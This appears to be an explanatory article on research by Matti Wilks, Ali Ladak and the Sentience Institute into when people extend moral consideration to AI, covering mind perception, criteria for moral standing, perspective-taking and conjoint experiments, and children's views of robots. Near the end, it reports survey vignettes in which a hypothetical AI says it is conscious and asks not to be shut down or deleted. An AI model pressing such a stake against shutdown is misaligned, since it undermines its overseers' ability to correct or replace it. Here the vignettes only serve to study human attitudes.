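# Matti Wilks and Edinburgh research on the moral consideration of AI

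## How Wilks, Ladak and the Sentience Institute came to work together

Matti Wilks is a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh who studies whom people care about morally, and why. Psychologists use the term *moral circle* for the boundary around the beings that a person or society treats as mattering morally. Family and friends are near the middle, strangers and animals further out, and robots and chatbots at or near the edge. With Ali Ladak, a researcher at Edinburgh and at the Sentience Institute, a small American think tank, Wilks has studied when people extend moral concern to artificial intelligence (AI).

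Most of this research is about *moral consideration*, the concern that people actually have for a being's welfare and interests. It leaves open whether AIs have *moral standing*, meaning that people owe them such consideration for their own sake, whatever anyone thinks. Wilks studies moral consideration. In a podcast interview, Sentience Institute's *Matti Wilks on human-animal interaction and moral circle expansion* (2023), she pointed out that she is not a philosopher: "My job is to understand what other people think." Ladak has written about both moral consideration and moral standing.

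### Wilks and the moral circle

Wilks's doctoral research at the University of Queensland was on how children see in-groups and out-groups in response to immoral behaviour, according to her student page, UQ's *Matti Wilks*. She finished in 2018, spent part of that year at Princeton's Center for Human Values and was at Yale from 2019 to 2021, according to her staff profile, the University of Edinburgh's *Matti Wilks*. At Yale she worked with the psychologist Paul Bloom. She also published a paper with him on how children and adults rank humans against animals, according to Sentientism's *Matti Wilks*. The Edinburgh profile lists her as a lecturer but is probably out of date, since Knowing Animals (2025), a podcast on animals and ethics, introduced her in August 2025 as a reader, a senior British rank just below professor.

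AI entered Wilks's research as another kind of distant other. In *Dr Matti Wilks*, a profile for Edinburgh's Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities (IASH), she groups artificial entities with animals and people who are remote in space, culture or time. In the 2023 interview, she guessed that much of what predicts concern for animals, such as how intelligent people think they are, would also predict concern for artificial minds. She expected a higher barrier for AI, though, because it isn't made of the same material as humans, as a dog is, and because people who would rather not care about a being will seize on any doubt about its mind. Researchers at the Sentience Institute call part of this *substratism*, by analogy with speciesism: giving a being less moral consideration because of what it is made of. Wilks offered all of these ideas as speculation and said she wanted to see data.

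She also raised two problems with measuring moral circles. She told the Sentience Institute that a white supremacist and a chair both end up on the outskirts of the circle, the first because people think him immoral and the second because they think it morally irrelevant. A low score for an AI could mean either. In a study with Bastian Jaeger, she also found that differences between the beings under judgment account for only about 30% of the variation in moral concern. Differences between the people judging account for roughly another 30%, and about 30% more comes from the interaction between the two, with particular people caring about particular beings. If anything similar holds for AI, experiments that vary only the AI will miss much of what influences people's answers.

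### Ladak and the institute

Ladak has postgraduate degrees in economics and cognitive science. According to the Sentience Institute's staff page, he previously worked at an economic consultancy and then at Charity Entrepreneurship, where he compared global health and development policies.

The institute opened in 2017 with a focus on farmed animals. In *2021 End of Year Summary*, Ladak (2021) described how it added a second focus, artificial sentience, in late 2020. *Sentience* is the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. The institute reasoned that almost all sentient beings today are biological, but that artificial ones could be much more common in the far future, and hardly any organisation was working to include them in the moral circle. In *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, Pauketat (2021) wrote that the institute regards widening the moral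 circle as a key strategy for reducing "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

Part of the plan was to influence academics. Ladak wrote in 2021 that the literature on the moral consideration of artificial entities was growing fast and that there was a time-sensitive chance to steer it. A year later, the Sentience Institute (2022) described its main activity as research meant to build a field of "digital minds" studies. Its staff also ran a nationally representative US survey, hosted calls between organisations interested in the topic and produced a podcast, on a budget of roughly $154,000 for the year to date. Digital minds remained the institute's focus in *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), though its staff still collected some data on animal farming.

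In January 2023, Michael Dello-Iacovo, the podcast's host, asked Wilks about field-building, which she called probably necessary but not sufficient. She said that once academics take up a topic, journalists cover it and the public then starts to think about it, but that advocacy and public discussion are still needed. She encouraged the institute to carry on, and asked it for literature reviews, tests of practical interventions and advice on making her more abstract findings useful to activists.

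By April 2025, Wilks was on the institute's advisory board. The web page where Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2025) announced a joint paper lists her in that role, Ladak as a researcher and Jacy Reese Anthis as co-founder. The paper, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, is a survey of 26 entities. Its title page lists Ladak at both Edinburgh and the institute, and Wilks and a fourth author, Steve Loughnan, at Edinburgh. Ladak had both affiliations by January 2023, when he published a philosophical article that listed him at the institute and at the Edinburgh school he shares with Wilks and Loughnan.

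Others in the school work on AI and morality separately from Wilks. For example, Technomoral Futures' project page *Navigating the Complexities of Artificial Moral Advisors* describes Yuxin Liu's doctorate, under Shannon Vallor and Adam Moore, on machines that give moral advice. Ladak has also published on AI and morality without Wilks. The bibliography of *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) credits the experiment on eleven features of AIs to Ladak, Jamie Harris and Anthis, and a 2025 paper on public scepticism about AI consciousness to Ladak and Lucius Caviola.

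The Sentience Institute exists to expand the moral circle. Wilks advises it as a board member, Ladak works for it and Anthis helped to found it, so their joint papers are not an outside check on the institute's other findings. Wilks also has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by the most cost-effective means. Giving What We Can's *Matti Wilks* lists her as a trustee of that charity's British arm. However, the team behind the 2025 survey registered its hypotheses and analyses in advance, released its data and code, and went through an Edinburgh ethics committee. The survey also found that people think ChatGPT is about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, a result that an advocate for digital minds would be unlikely to invent. Preregistration does little about the choice of questions, though, which the institute's interests plainly affect. Wilks finds the suspicion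 lopsided. She said in the interview that people often ask about her motives but never ask the same of researchers who study prejudice against humans.

### Moral agents, moral patients and perceived minds

Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks reviewed the psychology in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). People can regard an AI as a *moral agent*, which can do right or wrong and bears responsibility, or as a *moral patient*, which others can treat rightly or wrongly. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, while a competent adult is both. The corresponding capacities are called *moral agency* and *moral patiency*.

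People attribute a fair amount of moral agency to AIs but little moral patiency. Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stuart and Kneer told participants about a human, a corporation or a robot whose choice of fertilizer polluted the groundwater. Participants blamed the robot somewhat, but less than the human or the corporation. On patiency, Pauketat and Anthis found that people put "artificial intelligence" and "robots" further from the centre of their moral circles than apple trees and murderers.

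The usual explanation is *mind perception*, the attribution of mental capacities to another being. In the study that made the idea popular, Gray and colleagues showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked what each could do or feel. The answers varied along two dimensions, mental agency (the capacity to plan and act, as distinct from moral agency) and experience (the capacity to sense and feel). The robot scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on mental agency, and about as low as a dead person on experience. Other researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions instead, but later work on robots has supported the original two.

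Gray and his co-authors then linked perceptions of mind to moral judgments. In their theory, people attribute moral agency mainly because they perceive mental agency, and moral patiency mainly because they perceive experience. This implies that if a machine seems to plan but not to feel, people will blame it well before they protect it. The studies of fertilizer and moral circles show roughly this pattern.

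People seem to give an AI more moral consideration when it shows signs of feeling. They attribute more experience, and in turn more moral patiency, to social robots than to robots with an economic purpose, and they are less willing to sacrifice a robot in a moral dilemma if it has the capacity for experience. Traits of the observer matter too, and the *Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* review includes some that have no counterpart in judgments of humans, such as identifying as a science-fiction fan. The institute's study of 300 US residents found that the strongest predictors of concern for AIs included this fan identity, substratism, positive emotions and techno-animism, which is roughly the belief that technological objects can have spirits. These are correlations, so science fiction may make people care about robots, or people who already find robots sympathetic may read more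 of it.

### What would give an AI moral standing

None of this settles what people owe to AIs. Ladak (2023), in *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, takes up that question directly. On the definition he adopts, an entity has moral standing if people judging an action morally should give at least some weight to that entity or its interests for their own sake. He takes it as a starting point that sentient AIs would qualify and asks whether any others would. (He stays neutral on whether standing is a metaphysical fact, and asks what should lead people to grant it.)

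Ladak considers nine candidate criteria: sentience, consciousness, cognition, life, carrying information, social relations, behaviour, the potential to develop a relevant capacity, and membership of a class whose members typically have such a capacity. To choose between them, he borrows a test from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, under which an interest is morally relevant if it *matters to* the entity that has it. The reasoning is that there is no reason to take something into account for an entity's sake if it makes no difference to that entity. As Ladak applies it, the test requires both interests and a subject to whom they matter.

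| Entity | Does it have interests? | Is there a subject they matter to? | Ladak's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient being | Yes | Yes | Qualifies |
| Conscious being with preferences but no good or bad feelings | Yes | Arguably | Strong case |
| Complex agent with goals but no consciousness | Yes | Unclear | Plausible |
| Being that experiences colours and nothing else | No | Arguably | Does not qualify |
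| Plant | Plausibly | Unlikely | Does not qualify |
| Rock | Hardly | No | Does not qualify |

The second row comes from David Chalmers, who calls such beings Vulcans, after the characters in *Star Trek*, and thinks it clearly wrong to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. The third row comes mostly from Kagan, who imagines a civilisation of robots that have plans and preferences but no consciousness. A scientist is about to dissect one of them while its mother begs for its life, and Kagan finds the dissection horrendous. Ladak fairly replies that the pleading mother makes it hard to know whether we are reacting to the robot's goals. Ladak says he does not know whether things can matter to such a robot, yet a page later he counts it among the plausible cases. The argument for Vulcans is much stronger than the argument for unconscious machines.

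The main objection is that sentience is necessary. Peter Singer argues that a stone has no interests because it cannot suffer, whereas a mouse can. Ladak, following Kagan, answers that the mouse also has preferences and goals, which the stone lacks, so the comparison does not show that suffering is the difference that matters. David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum hold that having a preference involves being disposed to feel good when it is satisfied or bad when it is frustrated. Ladak responds with the example of a chess program, which has a goal and arguably prefers some positions to others without necessarily feeling anything about them.

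Oscar Horta's version is harder to dismiss. Suppose a stranger tells you she wants to become a doctor, and ten years later you remember her and hope she succeeded. If preferences count without any feeling attached, her success benefits you even though you never hear of it, which Horta finds absurd. Ladak counters that a person whose partner cheats is harmed even if they never find out. Perhaps they are, but the deceived person is sentient. The example suggests that sentient beings can be harmed in ways they don't experience, and a defender of the sentience criterion can accept that without granting moral consideration to a being that has never felt anything.

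Ladak still gives most credence to the view that all and only sentient entities should qualify, but he asks how to act while unsure. One of the rules he considers is to maximise expected value. Suppose you are 70% confident in the sentience-only view and 30% confident that some non-sentient AIs count too, and you could damage one of them for a small gain. He sets the value of the damage at +1 if the first view is right and −10 if the second is, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3. Holding back is worth −1 on the first view and 0 on the second, or −0.7 in expectation, so the rule favours holding back. With those values, it does so for any credence in the second view above one in six. The values are invented, and the result depends mostly on the size of the −10.

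Ladak's last arguments are strategic, and they begin to blur what people owe to AIs with what people will grant them. One is that humans may do better if they treat capable AIs cooperatively early on, whether or not those AIs feel anything. Another is that putting more weight on cognition might get AIs accepted sooner as candidates for moral standing. Ladak bases this suggestion on a survey that asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, whether future AIs could have emotions or cognition. The average answer was 38.6 for emotions and 70.9 for cognition. This is a reason to campaign on cognition, but it isn't evidence that cognition is the correct criterion. In the institute's 2021 national survey, about 75% of US residents agreed that *sentient* AIs deserve respect, and 48% agreed that they deserve a place in the moral circle. This suggests that many people already accept a version of the principle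 Ladak starts from but doubt that a machine will ever meet it.

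## Does imagining an AI's point of view make people care about it?

People who doubt that a machine could ever feel anything might change their minds if asked to imagine that it does. Psychologists use the term *perspective taking* for actively considering another individual's thoughts and feelings. In earlier experiments it improved attitudes towards people of other races, elderly people, disabled people and the natural environment, and Steven Pinker has suggested that it helps explain why moral circles have widened over history. *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2023) tested whether it also works for a farmed pig and an artificial mind.

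### Why the experiments had a neutral group

In the usual experiment, researchers ask one group of readers to take someone's perspective and another group to stay objective. A difference between the groups could mean that imagining someone's feelings makes readers warmer, or that readers sympathise by default and trying to stay objective makes them colder. In 2020, McAuliffe and colleagues pooled the existing experiments and found that the difference came mostly from the instruction to stay objective, at least for *empathic concern* (feelings such as compassion and warmth towards someone else).

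All of those experiments were about humans, though. McAuliffe and colleagues thought encouragement might do more for beings who don't usually attract empathy, and pigs and AIs are obvious candidates. Ladak and colleagues therefore added a third group that received no instruction. If perspective taking adds anything to people's normal reactions, readers who try it should end up more concerned than this group.

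The team predicted that imagining an AI's point of view would make people care about it more. They expected this to happen through empathic concern and *self-other overlap*, the extent to which people see another being as part of themselves.

The first study began with 276 Americans from Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept the 271 who passed the attention checks. Everyone read an article about a pig's life in a crowded indoor space, the physical and psychological damage this did, and the pig's slaughter. On a scale from 1 to 7, average moral concern for farmed pigs was 5.12 in the perspective group, 4.72 in the neutral group and 4.93 in the objective group. Chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in five (p = 0.22), so the instruction had no clear effect. It also didn't clearly affect concern for farmed animals in general, or speciesism.

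### The emulated factory worker

The second study had 273 American participants and was about *whole brain emulations*, hypothetical AIs that engineers would make by scanning a human brain and building a software model of it. Participants first read about a future in which humans use emulations as workers. They then got one of the same three instructions and read an article about an emulation working in a factory. The article described its unpleasant working conditions, the psychological harm they caused, and how its owners eventually shut it down as obsolete.

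An emulation should be easy to empathize with, since its mind is a model of a human one. But it is very different from a chatbot, and participants found the article about the emulation much less believable than the one about the pig (2.51 compared with 4.32 out of 5).

Participants rated how strongly they had felt various emotions while reading. Six of these made up the empathic concern score: compassionate, sympathetic, tender, warm, moved and soft-hearted. For self-other overlap, they chose which of seven pictures of increasingly overlapping circles best showed their relationship with the emulation. They also said how much moral concern they thought they should show emulations.

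The last measure was a new Substratism Scale, for prejudice based on a mind's substrate (the material it is made of). Ladak and colleagues adapted six statements from an existing Speciesism Scale, such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", and averaged people's agreement with them. People answered the six items very consistently (Cronbach's α, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.92). But it isn't clear that the scale isolates prejudice about material, because someone with nothing against silicon could still agree with that statement if they think artificial beings feel nothing. Ladak and colleagues say the measure needs more work.

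| Average score (1 to 7) | Take its perspective | No instruction | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Substratism | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Empathic concern | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Self-other overlap | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |

The instructions changed what readers paid attention to. Readers in the perspective group reported the most focus on the emulation's feelings, and those in the objective group reported the least. But moral concern for emulations was almost identical in all three groups, and if anything slightly lower in the perspective group. The differences in substratism were also well within the range expected by chance.

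Empathic concern and overlap did differ between groups. The perspective group's empathic concern for an AI was half a point higher than the objective group's, mostly because the objective group felt less concern than the neutral group. The perspective group was only 0.21 points above the neutral group, which isn't a reliable difference. With only the usual two groups, the whole half point would have looked like an effect of perspective taking.

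For the pig, about half of the gap in empathic concern came from encouragement. Ladak and colleagues speculate that the effect of a prompt depends on distance. People feel for those close to them without prompting, and a prompt helps somewhat with a pig, but an emulation may be too remote for a prompt to work. This is possible, but two targets are too few to show how the effect changes with distance, and the emulation article was also harder to believe.

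### How a gain can disappear from the total

Ladak and colleagues nevertheless report that perspective taking had positive effects *via* empathic concern and overlap. This finding comes from a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of an instruction into the parts that go through particular feelings and the rest.

The figures below compare the objective group with the perspective group in standardised units. A negative number means the objective group showed less moral concern for emulations, and zero means no effect.

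1. **Total effect.** The objective group's concern was very slightly higher, which gives a total of 0.03.
2. **From instruction to feeling.** Staying objective lowered empathic concern. The published averages imply a coefficient of roughly −0.17.
3. **From feeling to concern.** Among people with the same instruction and the same self-other overlap, those with more empathic concern also had more moral concern. The published correlations imply a coefficient of roughly 0.4.
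4. **Indirect effect.** Multiplying the two coefficients gives the effect through empathic concern, −0.07. The same procedure for self-other overlap gives −0.05.
5. **Direct effect.** This is the difference between the groups that remains after accounting for both feelings, and it was 0.14.

The total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects:

0.03 ≈ 0.14 − 0.07 − 0.05

(The right-hand side comes to 0.02 because of rounding.) So the objective group felt less warmth and closeness, which should have reduced its concern by about 0.12, but its concern wasn't lower. Its members showed more concern than people in the perspective group who felt equally warm and close. The two opposite effects roughly cancelled out, a pattern statisticians call competitive mediation.

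Both indirect effects were statistically significant, but the one through overlap was only just significant. That effect was no longer significant when the team controlled for personal distress and characteristics such as age, politics and diet. Neither indirect effect was significant in the comparison with the neutral group.

### Did staying objective help?

To explain the 0.14, Ladak and colleagues suggest that detachment let people think about beings they had rarely considered before and conclude that species or substrate doesn't matter morally. If they are right, the instruction to stay detached, which psychologists normally use as a control, could itself widen the moral circle.

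Wilks told the Sentience Institute about a study, unpublished at the time, that offers a little outside support for this. People who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge to donate to charity scored higher than a comparison group on traits such as open-minded thinking, and they also had wider moral circles.

The emulation study gives the idea much less support. If people had reasoned their way to the view that substrate is irrelevant, their substratism should have fallen, but the objective group had the highest average substratism, and the direct effect on it was practically zero. The objective group also showed no more concern for emulations than the neutral group did. The pig study fits the idea better, because speciesism was lowest in the objective group and the direct effect there was significant, but neither study measured how carefully participants reasoned.

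Part of the apparent benefit of objectivity could also come from overestimating the effect of empathy. The team randomly assigned the instructions but couldn't randomly assign empathy. Someone who already likes robots might both feel for the emulation and think it matters, without the first causing the second. In that case, the coefficient in step 3 would be too large, and so would the losses in step 4. Because the total effect stays near zero, the direct effect would then be too large by the same amount. Ladak and colleagues advise caution about interpreting step 3 causally. Their extra controls mostly made little difference, but none measured people's existing attitudes to AI.

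With around 90 people per group, the study can't rule out a modest benefit from perspective taking, since the margin of error on the total effect runs from about −0.11 to 0.17. The results do make a large benefit unlikely, at least from a single instruction before a short article.

### Differences between the people judging

People's moral concern for emulations varied widely. The standard deviation within each group was between 1.8 and 1.95 points, while the group averages differed by at most 0.1 points. The instruction explained about 0.1% of the variation.

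Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, found the same kind of disagreement across the whole moral circle. Among 836 people in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, the interaction between the being and the person judging it explained as much of the variation in moral concern as either did alone. Wilks recalled this study in her interview, putting the three shares at about 30% each. With such an interaction, one person might put robots above pigs while another does the reverse, so no single message about AI is likely to work equally well on everyone.

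*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022), the institute's study of 300 US residents, examined which traits and demographics predict sympathy for AIs. Ladak and Wilks gave feedback on it. Together, the traits and demographics explained 70% of the variation in one outcome, moral exclusion, which includes denying that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings. Substratism had the largest coefficient (0.48), followed by techno-animism (−0.38), identifying as a science-fiction fan (−0.36) and positive emotions towards AIs (−0.29). Traits with negative coefficients were associated with less exclusion.

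The result for substratism is less informative than it looks, because the scale partly measures what it is used to predict. People who agree that artificial beings always count for less than humans will tend to deny that fairness applies to them. The result for science fiction is more surprising, because being a fan isn't a moral opinion. Several plausible traits predicted little, including openness to experience, a preference for social hierarchy and the fear that robots will take jobs or resources.

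The traits also predicted attitudes much better than behaviour. Participants could donate some of a $2 bonus, and gave 29 cents on average. The traits explained only 19% of the variation in donations, and the best predictor was a diet that restricts animal products. But most of the donations went to an animal charity and a wildlife charity, so they are weak evidence of willingness to pay for AI welfare.

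### Children and robots

People's judgments also differ by age. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom found in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025) that young children give robots quite a lot of moral consideration, while adults give them little. The paper's term "perceived moral standing" is close to what moral consideration means here. Reinecke led the work, and Wilks helped conceive and design it.

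In the first of four experiments, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy who pushed "Drew" to the ground and called him a mean name. Drew was a human boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. The children rated how much this hurt Drew, from 0 to 3, and what he could do and feel. In the second experiment, 156 adults answered the same questions.

| Average rating (0 to 3) | Human boy | Robot | Toy bear |
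|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, according to children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Harm, according to adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Experience, according to children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Experience, according to adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Adults thought the robot could feel about as much as the toy could, but they credited the robot with a fair amount of mental agency (1.79).

The third experiment traced the change in 148 children aged 5 to 10. Reinecke and colleagues now asked whether it was okay to push or insult Drew, since children who think a robot can be hurt may still not care about it. Older children found mistreating the robot more acceptable and attributed less experience to it. Across the three targets, perceived experience predicted these moral judgments better than perceived agency did.

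The younger children may only have been playing along, so in the fourth experiment, showing concern meant giving something up. Each of 151 children could keep four tokens towards a prize or give some away to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Against the team's prediction, the children didn't give significantly more to the boy than to the robot. They gave the robot more than the rock, and older children gave the robot less than younger children did. But the experiment didn't rule out playing along, because some children gave tokens to the rock too, and all of them chose in front of an experimenter, which may have made them generous.

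As with robots, concern for other distant beings seems to shrink with age. In *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) argue that younger children often feel a broader obligation to help strangers, faraway people and animals than older children and adults do. They offer two possible reasons. Younger children may see another's need as more severe, and older children may absorb the idea that people are free to choose whom they help. The second reason fits some differences between countries. In Germany and the United States, older children thought that only parents had to help a child in need, while in India and Japan they generally still expected friends and strangers to help. In Uganda, older children expected this even more than younger ones did.

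In her interview, Wilks similarly said that young children learn a simple rule, such as "help others", and only later learn that resources are limited and see how adults actually behave. She thinks the preference for humans over animals is probably learned socially, because it appears late, after many other biases.

It is less clear that this explains the results for robots. Marshall and colleagues compare family with strangers, near with far, and humans with animals. A ten-year-old who stops protecting robots may be no less generous than before, but have learned that the robots around her don't feel anything. The large drop in perceived experience suggests this.

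### Why AIs may be harder to care about than animals

Wilks expects AIs to face higher barriers than animals for three reasons, the first of which is what they are made of. The two perspective-taking studies are consistent with this. Concern averaged around 5 for farmed pigs and around 4 for emulations, even though an emulation has a copy of a human mind. But different people took part in the two studies, and many of those who read about the emulation may not have believed in it.

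The second reason is that people may see artificial minds as unnatural. Wilks found that children as young as five prefer an apple from a tree to one from a laboratory, but she is less sure that people react the same way to AI. Worries about naturalness seem mostly to concern things that enter the body, such as food and medicine, and most AIs stay outside it. She wondered whether people would react differently to computer parts that replaced pieces of someone's brain.

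Her third reason is motivated doubt. People who expect to eat meat see animals as having less of a mind, which makes eating them easier to justify. People who want to use AIs would have a similar motive, and it is much easier to doubt that a machine feels than that a pig does. The doubt may still be correct, and these studies can't show whether people are wrong about the minds of current AIs.

Wilks has therefore come to think that much depends on removing people's reasons not to care, for instance by making concern less demanding, though she had no concrete proposal for how. She suggested asking people to care somewhat more about distant beings rather than equally about all of them. She also pointed to a study by her former supervisor James Kirby, in which compassion training widened people's moral circles for at least a couple of weeks. That training is a much longer intervention than two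 sentences of instructions, and she didn't say that it had changed attitudes to AIs in particular.

Positive contact might also make people care more about AIs, since it often reduces prejudice between human groups. Pauketat and Anthis found that people who more often used AIs, or saw media about them, were less inclined to exclude AIs from moral consideration. But people who already like AIs may also seek them out, and only an experiment could show whether contact itself has an effect.

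## Which features of an AI make harming it seem wrong?

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) varied eleven features of an AI to compare how much each affects people's judgments about harming it. The perspective-taking studies, by contrast, kept the AI the same and changed how people read about it.

Wilks is not an author of this paper, and the acknowledgments don't mention her. The published version lists Ladak's affiliation as Edinburgh, while an earlier preprint by the same three people, *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, lists only the Sentience Institute. The two versions report the same data but explain it differently.

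### Thirteen choices between two AIs

Most earlier experiments had varied only one or two features, so they couldn't show which features matter most. Ladak, Harris and Anthis used a *conjoint experiment*, a method common in market research, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. They tested seven features that researchers had often studied and four that people in a pretest rated as important.

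The participants were 1,163 US residents recruited through Prolific. Each of them made 13 choices between two "artificial beings", a term that covered robots, computer programs and copies of human brains, whether they exist now or only in the future. For each pair, participants said which being it would be more morally wrong to harm. To keep the task manageable, each participant saw only seven of the eleven features, and the same seven every time. The levels of those features varied at random. One pair looked like this:

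| Feature | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without the need for human control | To a great extent | To a great extent |
| Uses intelligence to achieve goals | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Acts on moral judgments | Not at all | Somewhat |
| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent | Somewhat |
| Has a complex program | Somewhat | Not at all |
| Purpose | Subject of scientific experiments | Social companionship |
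| Body | Robot-like | Human-like |

You can't tell from a single choice which feature mattered, because someone who picks AI B might care about its moral judgment, its purpose or its body. But participants evaluated 30,238 descriptions in total, and the levels of each feature were random. So when you compare all the AIs that had moral judgment with all those that didn't, the other features roughly balance out.

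An *average marginal component effect*, the result of such a comparison, is the change in the probability that people pick an AI as the more wrong to harm when one feature moves from its baseline to another level, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Raising moral judgment from "not at all" to "to a great extent" increased this probability by 23.7 percentage points. Participants always picked one of two AIs, so they picked the average AI half the time. Together with the published effects, this implies that they picked AIs with no moral judgment about 38% of the time, those with some about 50%, and those with a lot about 62%.

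These are averages over many pairings and many people. An effect of 23.7 points doesn't mean that 23.7% of people care about moral judgment, because a few people who care about it a great deal could produce the same average as many who care a little. Nor does it settle any particular pair. Adding up the published effects for the pair above suggests that about 65% of people would pick AI B, but this assumes that each feature counts for the same amount whatever the others are. (The assumption is reasonable here, since Ladak and colleagues looked for interactions between features in the preprint and found no systematic ones.)

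### Moral judgment and emotion came out on top

All eleven features made people more likely to say that harming an AI would be worse. The table gives the effects for nine of them, in percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Feature | Somewhat | To a great extent |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Emotion expression | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Emotion recognition | 10.9 | 18.4 |
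| Cooperation | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Body (robot-like, then human-like) | 6.6 | 15.9 |
| Damage avoidance | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Complexity | 5.5 | 9.1 |

Ladak and colleagues measured each feature's effect against a baseline of "not at all" or, for body type, no physical body. They then compared the features in pairs and sorted them into three groups. Moral judgment and emotion expression had the strongest effects, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance. Emotion recognition, cooperation and a human-like body came next, and the other features had weaker effects.

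Intelligence is hard to rank against the other features because its lowest level was "somewhat". The team didn't include an AI with no intelligence because it could hardly recognize emotions or make moral judgments. Raising intelligence from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" added 8.4 points. The same step added 12.4 points for moral judgment, 7.7 for cooperation and 4.4 for autonomy, so intelligence may well belong in the middle group.

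Another reason purpose is hard to rank is that purposes don't come in amounts, so the size of the effect depends on which ones the researchers offer. Ladak and colleagues put purpose in the weakest group. People were 8 to 12 points less likely to pick an AI made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments than one made for companionship. Including a robot built for war might have produced a much bigger gap.

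All eleven features in the experiment had an effect, and autonomy's was one of the smallest. However, *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI, cites the experiment as showing that four features drive moral consideration, including autonomous decision-making.

The effect of a human-like body is more troubling, since it is hard to see why looks should matter morally. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), a study of robot abuse, also suggests that human-like design determines whether people extend moral consideration to robots, while people's own moral values shape how they reason about it. Ladak and colleagues doubt that people just infer a mind from a human-like body, because many of the descriptions also included more direct signs of a mind, such as expressing emotions. They suggest that people may just favour things that look like them. But participants weren't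 told whether the AI could feel anything, so they could still have used its body as a clue.

The preprint also reports that women gave more weight than men to emotion expression, emotion recognition, language and moral judgment. Conservatives gave more weight to an AI's body than liberals and moderates did, and less to whether it tried to avoid damage. Some of these differences were no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests.

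### A ranking without a minimum

The experiment shows how people rank AIs against each other, but it can't show how much they care about them. Participants who think it is never wrong to harm a machine still had to pick one AI from each pair. In the preprint, Ladak and colleagues found that these participants had almost the same preferences as the others. People seem able to rank AIs quite consistently without feeling that they owe them anything.

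In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people rated individual actions toward an AI. They widely accepted an organization shutting down an AI that says it is conscious and asks to continue existing. They also accepted someone deleting a personal AI that expresses feelings and asks not to be "killed". So expressing emotions can move an AI up the ranking even though people still accept deleting it.

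The choices were also hypothetical, and people don't always act on the preferences they state. For example, they say they value privacy but often give it away online. The sample came only from the United States and wasn't nationally representative. The study also measured moral consideration with a single question about harm, which leaves out other aspects, such as rights.

Participants might also have been thinking about the action instead of the AI, since kicking a robot is more violent than deleting a program. To check this, the team asked 20 new people to explain their choices. Most gave reasons about the AIs themselves, and most understood "harm" as any physical or psychological damage.

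The vague levels are a bigger problem for the ranking. "Somewhat cooperative" and "somewhat complex" may not describe equal amounts of each feature, and "to a great extent" could mean as much as a human or far more. Some features may have ranked higher partly because the same words suggest a bigger difference when applied to them. This matters more for the order of features with similar effects than for the broad pattern.

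### What happens when the AI is sentient

Ladak and colleagues left sentience off the list on purpose, because some people think AIs can't have feelings and would reject a description of one that did. They described behaviour instead, such as expressing emotions, and let participants draw their own conclusions about what was behind it. Since participants never had the option of choosing an AI with verified consciousness, the experiment can't show that people care more about behaviour than about consciousness, although *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites it as evidence that the public relies on behavioural cues "rather than verified consciousness".

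*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four later experiments that did describe an AI as sentient. Janet Pauketat, Daniel Shank, Aikaterina Manoli and Anthis posted the paper in December 2025 and published it in April 2026. It is the institute's work, not Edinburgh's. Pauketat, Manoli and Anthis are affiliated with the institute, Shank is at Missouri University of Science and Technology, and Ladak and Wilks are only thanked for feedback.

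The 2,702 participants, all from the United States, read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. The descriptions differed in what happened when a cool breeze came into the room:

- **Autonomous:** Corion turned itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead.
- **Not autonomous:** Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation.
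- **Sentient:** Corion felt intense pleasure and stayed content for a long time.
- **Not sentient:** Corion felt nothing.

Everyone then read about an afternoon when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. One experiment varied only autonomy (254 people) and another varied only sentience (256 people). The other two (741 and 1,451 people) varied both, so Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy meant more here than in the conjoint experiment, because the autonomous Corion had its own goals as well as freedom from human control.

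Participants rated how much of a mind Corion had. They also answered questions about AIs in general, such as whether AIs deserve respect, whether fairness applies to them and whether they might harm people. Each feature varied in three of the four experiments.

| Outcome | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perceived in Corion | Large increase | Larger increase |
| Moral consideration for AIs in general | Small increase | Small increase, larger than autonomy's when the same experiment varied both |
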